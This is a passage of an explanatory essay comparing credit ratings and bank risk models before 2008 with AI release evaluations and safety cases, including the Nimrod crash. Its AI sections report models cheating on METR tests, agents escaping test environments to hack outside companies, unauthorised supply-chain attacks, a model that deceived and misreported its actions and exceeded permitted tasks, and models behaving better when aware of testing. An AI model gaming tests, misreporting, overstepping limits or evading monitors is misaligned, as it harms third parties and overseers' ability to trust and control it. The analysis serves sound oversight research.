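| Value-at-risk of trading books | Banks, using models that regulators accepted | Managers, regulators, lenders | Capital of about 0.1 to 1% of trading assets | Yes, far too low by 2007 | Moderate, and better for the crash than for the boom |
| AAA ratings | Moody's, S&P, Fitch | Investors, banks, regulators | The sale of CDOs, and purchases by funds restricted to high grades | Slightly for mortgage securities, badly for CDOs | Strong for CDOs |
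| Risk weights and approved capital models | Regulators, and banks with regulators' approval | Banks, supervisors | Conduits with almost no capital, and a higher dividend at Northern Rock | Yes for AAA CDOs, not clearly for Northern Rock | Strong for conduits, weak for Northern Rock |
| Capital figures under the SEC's 2004 rule | The investment banks, using their own models | SEC supervisors | Smaller deductions from capital | Yes, Bear Stearns complied and collapsed | Weak |
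| Negligible risk of super-senior tranches | Risk departments at UBS and Citigroup, using the agencies' ratings | Senior managers | Tens of billions of dollars of tranches with little capital | Yes, badly | Fairly strong, but fees also mattered |
| AIG's loss model and its own AAA rating | AIG and the rating agencies | AIG's managers, banks that bought its swaps | Swaps without reserves, and less capital at customers | Yes for CDOs, and it omitted collateral calls | Strong for customers' capital relief, moderate for CDO swaps |

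The best evidence comes from deals whose contracts required the certificate and from places where firms faced different rules. Spanish and Portuguese banks, for example, had no exemption for conduits and sponsored none.

The SEC's 2004 rule fits the pattern least well, because three of the five firms had been more leveraged under the old rule. It supports only the narrower point that supervisors tolerated known weaknesses at a firm with an adequate capital ratio. The popular claim that the SEC had lifted a cap on borrowing was easy to believe for the same reason as the other five cases, so those need careful checking too.

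All six cases also involve heavy losses or a collapse, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often certificates do harm. The typical American bank saw the same AAA ratings as Citigroup but held a trivial amount of the tranches.

### What recurs

People repeatedly used a number for something it did not measure. Ratings estimated losses from default, but lenders also used them to decide how much cash to advance against a bond, a decision that depends on the price the bond would fetch next week. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed 77 people who worked in or around these markets for *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011), and found another example at S&P. In 2001 S&P needed a figure for the correlation between companies in the same industry. It chose 0.3, partly because this gave similar results to its older rule of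 thumb. According to one interviewee, it then used 0.3 as the correlation between securities backed by the same type of loan, such as subprime mortgages, because there had been too few defaults to estimate a reliable figure.

The choice did not look reckless, because the correlation estimated from mortgage losses between 1995 and 2002 was only 0.06. But house prices rose throughout that period. Another interviewee told MacKenzie that with a correlation of 0.5, CDOs made of BBB mortgage tranches would not have been worth creating.

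Many firms also made the same errors. At S&P and Fitch, as at Moody's, the CDO team took the mortgage team's ratings as given. The mortgage pools already contained loans from all over the country, so combining 100 pools removed little further regional risk. The CDO teams still gave credit for diversification, and so counted the benefit twice, because their methods came from corporate bonds, where combining many companies does remove a lot of risk. In 2006, S&P's software used a three-year default rate of about 0.5% for BBB asset-backed securities. By July 2009, 56% of the BBB subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. When a firm got into trouble, the likely buyers of its assets had made the same mistake and were short of capital too. If each firm had made a different mistake, others could have bought the assets.

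Banks also moved risk to wherever it was measured most leniently, including trading books, conduits and AIG. CDOs were supposed to pass credit risk from banks to outside investors. But MacKenzie cites an October 2008 International Monetary Fund estimate that banks had borne at least half of the $290 billion lost on CDOs of asset-backed securities, and insurers another 20 to 25%. This was mainly because banks had kept super-senior tranches or insured them with AIG.

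### Expectations about house prices

The certificates may have been only a symptom, with almost everyone wrong about house prices. Foote, Gerardi and Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, take this view in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012). They argue that borrowers, investors and banks made reasonable decisions given what they expected prices to do. Their main evidence is a Lehman Brothers report from August 2005, which estimated the losses on a pool of new subprime loans in five scenarios.

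| House prices | Probability Lehman's analysts gave | Estimated loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rise by about 5% a year or more (three scenarios) | 80% | 1 to 6% |
| No change | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall by 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts understood how much subprime loans depended on house prices. Even their worst scenario was too mild, because prices fell further than they had assumed, and by 2012 forecasters expected losses of about 22% on similar loans. Their mistake was to give a fall in prices a probability of only 5%. The average loss across their scenarios, weighted by probability, was at most just over 7%, so buying the loans looked sensible. On this account, a better default model would not have helped much, since the existing one worked well when given the right house prices.

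But the same figures cannot justify the AAA ratings on CDOs. If every mortgage pool lost 17.1%, a CDO made of BBB tranches would lose almost everything. A 5% chance of a total loss is an expected loss of 5%, about 3,000 times the limit that Moody's set for an Aaa bond over five years. Even if Lehman's analysts had overstated the chance of a crash tenfold, the expected loss would still have been about 300 times the limit. An investor could therefore share the general optimism about house prices and still have good reason to reject the rating.

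Foote and colleagues agree that the agencies' main failure was in rating CDOs, and they attribute it to a division within the industry. Analysts of mortgage securities modelled individual loans and could estimate the effect of falling house prices. CDO analysts relied on the past performance of BBB tranches, and their data included no nationwide fall in prices. In 2005 mortgage analysts at UBS published work indicating that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while the same bank was creating and buying CDOs made up of them. The paper leaves open whether those who saw the danger had no incentive to speak up or whether nobody listened.

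Foote and colleagues also point out that bubbles have formed in Dutch tulips, Florida land and technology shares without mortgage securities or modern financial products. This is a good reason to doubt that ratings caused the housing boom, but it explains less about the banking crisis. They suggest that American limits on borrowing to buy shares, introduced after the 1929 crash, may have stopped the fall in technology shares from causing a financial crisis. Banks faced much weaker limits on buying AAA mortgage securities with borrowed money. Optimism can thus explain why so many people bought houses and mortgages, while ratings and risk weights help explain why the losses fell on institutions with so little equity.

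The two explanations also call for different policies. Foote and colleagues argue that if nobody can predict or prevent bubbles, governments should make the housing finance system able to withstand large price changes, instead of concentrating on disclosure and incentives. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply from an American research organisation, objects that shared optimism does not excuse the regulators of mortgage lending, because households were betting many times their wealth on a market where they were unlikely to be the well-informed party.

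### What insiders did with their own money

Bankers' own house purchases are better evidence of what they believed than their later testimony. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses public records to trace the home purchases and sales of people on the attendance list of a large securitisation conference in 2006. Most were middle managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors, whose work involved creating or investing in mortgage securities. The paper compares them with stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and lawyers who did not specialise in property, two groups who should have known less about the housing market.

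The managers neither sold houses before 2007 nor avoided buying more, as they should have done if they had known that a crash was coming. From 2004 to 2006 they bought second homes and moved to more expensive houses, and their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the boom was more extreme, than around New York. Managers at firms whose shares did badly in the crisis also did particularly badly with their own homes.

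Large bonuses may explain some of the purchases, since people buy houses to live in and to show off as well as to invest. The comparison with stock analysts partly allows for this, because the analysts worked for similar firms and probably received bonuses too. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether the managers had protected themselves in other ways, for example by betting against housing shares.

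The result makes it hard to argue that the people who built these securities generally knew that house prices were about to collapse. It does not show whether the reassuring loss estimates they worked with made them optimistic or their own optimism shaped the estimates. The house purchases also do not show what they thought about subprime borrowers or CDO ratings, so a manager could have been confident about house prices in his own neighbourhood and still doubted the bonds he sold.

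### Runs, rescues and pay

Another explanation emphasizes short-term lenders. Foote and colleagues think the most damaging lack of information arose during the crisis, when banks knew that others had lost hundreds of billions of dollars but not which ones. This uncertainty helps explain why the crisis reached firms with few bad assets. It also fits Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy MacKenzie attributes only in small part to CDO losses. But much of the short-term debt that later disappeared also depended on ratings, which lenders had used to help set their haircuts. Northern Rock is the clearest exception, since its funding would have been dangerous even with a perfect model of default.

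Expected government rescues are harder to assess. A bank that counts on a rescue has a reason to prefer assets that earn a little in most years and lose heavily in a catastrophe, and a super-senior tranche is such an asset. UBS's refusal of other risks is some evidence against this motive, although a trader might have had it even if the board did not. Whatever the motive, the low capital requirement made the position cheaper to hold.

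Foote and colleagues dispute the argument that bankers took fees and bonuses for selling bad securities and left others with the losses. They argue that insiders lost the most. Bear Stearns executives had invested heavily in two of the firm's hedge funds that held subprime securities, and Lehman's staff owned nearly a third of their company. They also estimate what lenders would have lost under a Dodd-Frank rule that requires them to keep 5% of the risk of some mortgages. Lenders made $791 billion of subprime loans in 2006 and 2007, so they would have kept about $40 billion of the risk, and a 35% loss on that would have cost them $14 billion. Eight firms each lost more than $14 billion on mortgages, so the rule would have required less exposure than the industry actually chose.

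This is stronger evidence against a deliberate fraud on outsiders than against the influence of pay in general. An executive who lost a fortune in shares in 2008 may already have earned another in bonuses, and a trader on a CDO desk had less to lose than the chief executive. MacKenzie heard that managers who were building CDOs complained about the quality of the mortgage securities but bought them anyway, because they had to complete the deal to earn their fees. Bad incentives at that level are compatible with a sincere belief in rising house prices.

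### Buying without believing

The rating mattered to these managers whether or not they agreed with it. MacKenzie quotes a survey in which 74% of American investment fund managers and 78% of European ones had a minimum rating for at least some purchases. Dealers knew roughly what extra yield buyers would expect for each grade, so they could design a bond to earn a grade and sell it at that grade's usual price. In June 2006, a year before the crisis, one of MacKenzie's interviewees said that some investors "are constrained by ratings" and that his side of the market was "in the business of exploiting that".

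Some practitioners had little confidence in the calculations behind the grades. Bankers who used the Gaussian copula often estimated the correlation between companies from their share prices, a shortcut with "no theoretical justification", according to one textbook. Some of the people MacKenzie describes came to think that correlation was only a product of inadequate models, although others treated it as real and tradable. Around 2006 a few specialists at a rating agency applied the copula to the mortgages underneath a set of BBB tranches, instead of starting from the tranches' ratings. They got a correlation of about 0.8, compared with the usual assumption of about 0.3. Mortgage CDOs were not their responsibility and their method was crude, so they did not write up the result.

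MacKenzie's interviews show that an expert's doubts could have no effect on how the market behaved, as long as the published rating was AAA. He found his interviewees through one another, so the interviews cannot show how common such doubts were.

The interviews also help to settle whether investors had enough information. Foote and colleagues emphasise that issuers supplied detailed data on the loans, whereas a former Moody's executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that investors generally could not get it. According to MacKenzie's sources, traditional buyers of BBB tranches often asked for the loan records, took up to a week to study them, and sometimes made the bank replace part of the pool. Buyers of higher tranches almost never asked. By 2005 and 2006 CDOs had displaced the traditional BBB buyers, and CDO managers often had less than a day to check the bonds.

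A comparison within the agencies suggests that the rating method affected how much the market grew. Some CDOs held tranches of other CDOs made from company debt. One team rated both layers by modelling all the underlying company loans together, so it counted the benefit of diversification only once. These deals were less profitable than mortgage CDOs and never approached the same volume. Other differences between company debt and mortgages may have contributed, but this is close to the comparison that a test of false reassurance needs, because the same agencies rated similar structures with a stricter method.

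Skeptical investors could even increase exposure to mortgage risk. Hedge funds that expected subprime securities to fail bought credit default swaps on them, and banks created synthetic CDOs to sell the funds that protection. Each bet against the mortgages let another investor take on more mortgage risk when there were too few real BBB tranches to meet demand.

Morgan Stanley's largest loss shows that even traders who were sceptical of mortgages could trust the top tranches. One of its trading groups had built a $2 billion position that would pay if BBB mortgage tranches defaulted. Between September 2006 and January 2007 the same group took on the risk of super-senior tranches, which it evidently considered much safer. The trade lost $9 billion, just over half of the bank's total losses in the crisis. The traders were right about the mortgages but overestimated how much protection the lower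 tranches provided.

### Grading the three routes

In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated total losses at $1.4 trillion, so the $290 billion lost on CDOs was about a fifth of the total. The CDO losses fell heavily on a few important firms, making up about 62% of Citigroup's losses and half of AIG's, by the figures MacKenzie cites. Certificates therefore directly explain a minority of the losses, but much more of why those losses threatened the banking system. They do little to explain the rise in house prices, and they cannot account for Northern Rock's dependence on wholesale markets.

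The evidence for **permission** is strong. Low risk weights, rating requirements and swaps that reduced required capital let firms take larger positions whatever they believed. The evidence includes the growth of conduits under different national rules, AIG's customers, and the sale documents that made ratings a condition of issuing a CDO. Behn, Haselmann and Vig's work on German banks supports the same conclusion for internal models after Basel II. Adrian and Shin found a looser link between value-at-risk and leverage before the crash, and the SEC's rule probably added little. Permission also depends least on anyone's state of mind, so the explanation holds even if optimism about house prices, hopes of a rescue and bonuses also played a part.

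Belief in the risk models and ratings is a moderately strong explanation of the crisis. Traders at UBS and Morgan Stanley and managers at AIG clearly trusted super-senior tranches. But general optimism about house prices would have led to much of the same buying, and securitisation managers' own house purchases suggest that this optimism was real. Belief in the models and ratings explains the demand for the top tranches of CDOs, where even an optimist about house prices had reason to worry, much better than it explains the mortgage boom as a whole.

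**Distraction is a weak explanation for new exposure and a moderate one for why exposure was tolerated.** The main evidence is what Citigroup's chief executive and the SEC's Erik Sirri said afterwards. It is much less certain that better questions would have changed anything, because the SEC's staff already knew about Bear Stearns's main weaknesses and did not make the firm cut its leverage.

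## AI evaluations used to decide on release

AI developers have linked the release of new models to test results, much as banking regulators linked capital requirements to credit ratings and risk models. People use these tests, called AI evaluations, to judge a system's risk from what it can do or tends to do. A favourable result can be a risk certificate in the same sense as an AAA rating. But developers mostly write their own rules for acting on the results, and they run many of the tests themselves.

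### From test result to release

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines capability levels named High and Critical for each kind of severe harm it tracks, such as cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

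Testers first measure what the model can do. They may use a version without its usual safeguards, because refusals would hide its abilities. They combine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, with expert assessments. OpenAI then compares the results with the written levels. If the model reaches one, the company has to add safeguards, test them and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review these judgments and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. When the developer releases the model, it publishes a system card, a report on the tests, the safeguards and the known risks.

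A release can therefore rest on the developer's finding that the model falls short of a dangerous level and doesn't need the stronger safeguards, or on its judgment that its safeguards are sufficient for a model that has reached that level. Safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. A developer therefore has a reason to hope for a low result, just as banks had a reason to hope for low risk weights, although this does not show that any developer has biased a result.

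An evaluation can more easily show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better instructions or more attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities and should not be the main way of ensuring safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has stated that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

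### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR gives a model software tasks that take skilled people a known amount of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of 11 hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 11 hours.

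Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR's result depended on how it scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
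|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring the cheating has a defect. Counting it as failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

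Although the direct measurement had failed, METR still judged Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to automate AI research. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI itself and the long-term trend in AI. The judgment may well be right, but extrapolating from earlier models cannot detect a sudden jump in ability, which is one of the main reasons to test.

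METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model to be a low-risk incremental improvement. It based this judgment partly on its earlier finding that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it had examined. That finding covered models that did not exist yet, so it became less useful as new models differed more from GPT-5.

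Nobody outside OpenAI can know whether these assessments led to more exposure. The company released Sol to the public, but it might have done so even after a worse result. METR had no power to stop the release, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Tests that reached real systems

Testing for dangerous abilities is itself risky, because testers run a capable model on harmful tasks, sometimes without the safeguards that protect the public. They accept this risk because they believe the test environment is isolated from the internet. In 2026, that belief proved wrong at four large developers. The dates in the table come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

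| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What happened | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Its Claude models broke into three organisations | Anthropic found this by reviewing 141,000 past test runs |
| August 5 | Meta | A Muse model hacked another company | Meta blamed a configuration error in testing by the security firm Irregular |
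| September 18 | Google | Gemini had broken into three companies in May | Google disclosed it after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |

Agents are AI systems that carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) report in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that a contractor mistakenly connected Anthropic's test environment to the internet, and that nobody noticed the agents' break-ins at the time. They add that the public knows of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases only because the companies chose to disclose them. The hacked organisations had not agreed to take part in any test.

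OpenAI's case shows most clearly how people acted on their trust in the isolation. The agents were taking a hacking test when they got out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know until a week later. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of its newest models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so it had protected a dangerous test less well than an ordinary product. This is strong evidence of false reassurance, because OpenAI extended its monitoring once it learned that the isolation had failed.

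Misplaced trust is only part of the explanation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had appeared more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Like the SEC's supervisors at Bear Stearns, OpenAI had better information than the reassuring label provided but did not use it in time.

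OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, strengthened the isolation and set targets for responding to alerts. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These measures partly failed soon afterwards, on September 20, when a model in training that should have had no internet access reached a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. By November it had concluded that developers should not rely on isolation alone.

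### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI treated doubt about Astra as a reason for caution, whereas with Sol, METR had relied on the trend for its verdict after the measurement failed.

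Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than Sol on this test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched Astra build working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system. On September 1, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

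The difficulty of proving that a model lacks an ability does not weaken this finding, because Astra succeeded at the tasks. The result also probably reduced exposure. OpenAI had written the rule before it had the result, and afterwards it delayed parts of Astra's development and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers. Some of the delay, however, was a response to the Hugging Face attack, which had happened only weeks earlier.

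OpenAI still released Astra in September, relying on safeguards that it judged to "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker who made ten independent attempts at the same odds would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including separate programs that detect misuse. But the model's refusals alone could not justify the release.

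### Better behaviour in tests

OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might cause harm without a malicious user. It built simulated tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", where aligned means behaving as its developers intend.

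METR had warned in June that such an improvement could be hard to interpret. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Sol's reasoning had already shown considerable awareness of the test environment.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, and the result is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This single run does not show that Astra recognised OpenAI's tests.

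In a second set of tests, AISI found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. In late September The Next Web reported the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, in simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The absence of attacks in OpenAI's tests therefore did not carry over to a different test. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because AISI used different tasks and counted completed attacks, and a more skilful model completes more of the attacks it starts. AISI's result became public after OpenAI had begun to release Astra, so it is uncertain whether the result could have affected the decision.

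### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. OpenAI had made it more persistent with difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

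This is the clearest case of an evaluation reducing exposure, because OpenAI cancelled a planned launch after its own tests. Cancelling the launch reduced public exposure but does not settle how far employees could still use the model. The tests may not have been the only cause. OpenAI had paused training days earlier and was under public pressure, and its executives were due at a White House meeting the next day. Outsiders cannot check how close the model came to the bar, because the bar depended on OpenAI's judgment of the model's conduct.

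In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI wrote that no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to act, and that as far as he knew no model had been blocked, delayed or restricted before release. His deeper objection is that evaluators let development continue until somebody proves that a particular model is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that their work is safe. On that view, publishing a result can increase exposure to risk because the evaluation found nothing alarming. One reader replied that regulations such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 did exist, and that evaluators had helped to bring them about. Another thought that a law would be easier to pass once the testing organisations were in place.

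The two Astra decisions made part of the critic's claim out of date. But in both cases OpenAI acted voluntarily and on its own tests, so the decisions do not show that an outside evaluation can stop a release.

### Pledges to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is similar to OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer that pauses alone may let less careful rivals overtake it. But under the old pledge, a bad finding was supposed to stop development whatever competitors did, and the new version doesn't require that.

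It is unknown whether the change increased exposure, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done under the old policy. Its later conduct was fairly cautious. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models because the programs that detect misuse were not yet good enough. It had also limited the internal use of one model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In this case a poor result for a safeguard clearly reduced exposure.

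Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei described this as a precaution and not a response to an incident, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, an especially awkward time for a delay. A company can therefore hold back without a binding pledge, but the length of this delay depended on when the company was satisfied with its own progress.

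Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, with regulators able to block a release or even a company's internal use of a model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested developers agree on capability limits and prove that they have adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

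OpenAI would rely mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

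## Safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to AI

A test result can justify releasing a system only if somebody explains why it means the system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case sets out this explanation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the conditions in which people will use it. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases. International standards recommend them for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

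### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts from a top claim, usually that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Supporting claims justify it, each based on evidence such as test results, design records or past operation. The top claim applies only in that setting, so an argument that a lorry is safe on motorways does not cover mountain tracks.

In a safety case, the developer chooses the precautions and has to persuade a reviewer that they are enough, whereas with a checklist, a regulator decides in advance which precautions a design needs and an inspector confirms that they are there. Safety cases suit new technology, for which nobody yet knows what to put on a checklist, but they also mean that the organisation seeking approval usually writes the argument for its own approval.

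A test score doesn't include an argument for the conclusions people draw from it. Before 2008, lenders could use ratings of default risk to decide how much cash to advance against a bond without justifying that use. In a safety case, somebody has to write the justification down, so a reviewer can object to it.

Suppose a software company wants 200 employees to use an AI coding agent that works unattended for days. The top claim of the company's safety case is that the agent, used only on internal projects for the next three months, poses an acceptably low risk of damaging systems outside the company. Two other claims support it.

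| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot reach outside systems from its workspace | The network settings, and 200 attempts by testers to break out, all of which failed |
| If the agent starts to do something harmful, a monitor will stop it in time | Staff planted 300 harmful actions in records of the agent's work, and the monitor flagged 297 |

The argument is that outside damage requires both protections to fail. The testers saw no success in 200 escape attempts, but they would have about a 5% chance of that result even if one attempt in 67 (1.5%) would succeed. The monitor missed 1% of the planted actions. If the two failures are independent, about one attempt in 6,700 would get past both protections at that escape rate. If the attempts clever enough to break out are also the ones the monitor misses, it could be as many as one in 100. Neither test measured whether the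 protections fail together, which is the same problem Moody's had with correlated bonds.

A reviewer might also object that every planted action was harmful by itself. An agent that works for days could copy a password on Monday and use it on Wednesday, and a monitor that checks one action at a time could see each step as harmless. The 99% detection rate could therefore be correct and still not support the claim. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. Until the company answers it, only the isolation supports the top claim. The company could test a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, or narrow the setting to tasks that take less than an hour.

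According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

### The Nimrod safety case

The closest precedent for a falsely reassuring safety case comes from the Royal Air Force (RAF). On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a later speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes, and that the fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire protection.

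Aircraft of this type had a safety case completed about 18 months before the crash. The defence manufacturer BAE Systems wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to Haddon-Cave's 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

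Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* show that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire involving the aircraft's hot cross-feed duct, had both labels. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly. QinetiQ's independence gave little protection because it had the same false impression as its client.

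The review traced the poor work to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is only weak evidence about rare disasters. A fleet with a 3% chance of such a fire every year would have about a 40% chance of going 30 years without one. The RAF had also modified the Nimrod for refuelling in the air, so its flights before the change were weaker evidence about the modified aircraft. Banks made a similar mistake when they estimated value-at-risk from a few calm years.

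Resources also shrank between 1998 and 2006 while demands on the fleet grew, according to *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the review. Nobody adequately tracked trends in fuel leaks or analysed past duct failures. A better-written safety case would have had to compete for the same limited money and attention.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and that the RAF would then have avoided the loss. He compared the actual safety case with a good one, but showing that it gave false reassurance requires comparing it with having none. The RAF had flown Nimrods for decades before the safety case was written and would probably have kept flying them without it, so it seems unlikely to have caused more flights. It more plausibly led people to tolerate more risk, since anyone who believed that specialists had just examined the aircraft had less reason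 to look at the ducts again.

In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued in December 2009, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. The review called for shorter documents that the people who operate the equipment could understand. Its six principles for "Risk Cases", listed in Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, include "Succinct", "Home-grown" and "Document-lite". Yet a second Nimrod safety case cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

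Large organisations have reasons for writing safety documents other than finding hazards. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence recommends safety cases partly because the common law gives written evidence more weight than spoken testimony, and because written records help when staff leave. Both are sensible reasons to keep records, but a document written mainly to prove that somebody considered safety can serve both purposes even if nobody has found a hazard like the Nimrod's dangerous duct.

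### Leveson's criticism and the replies

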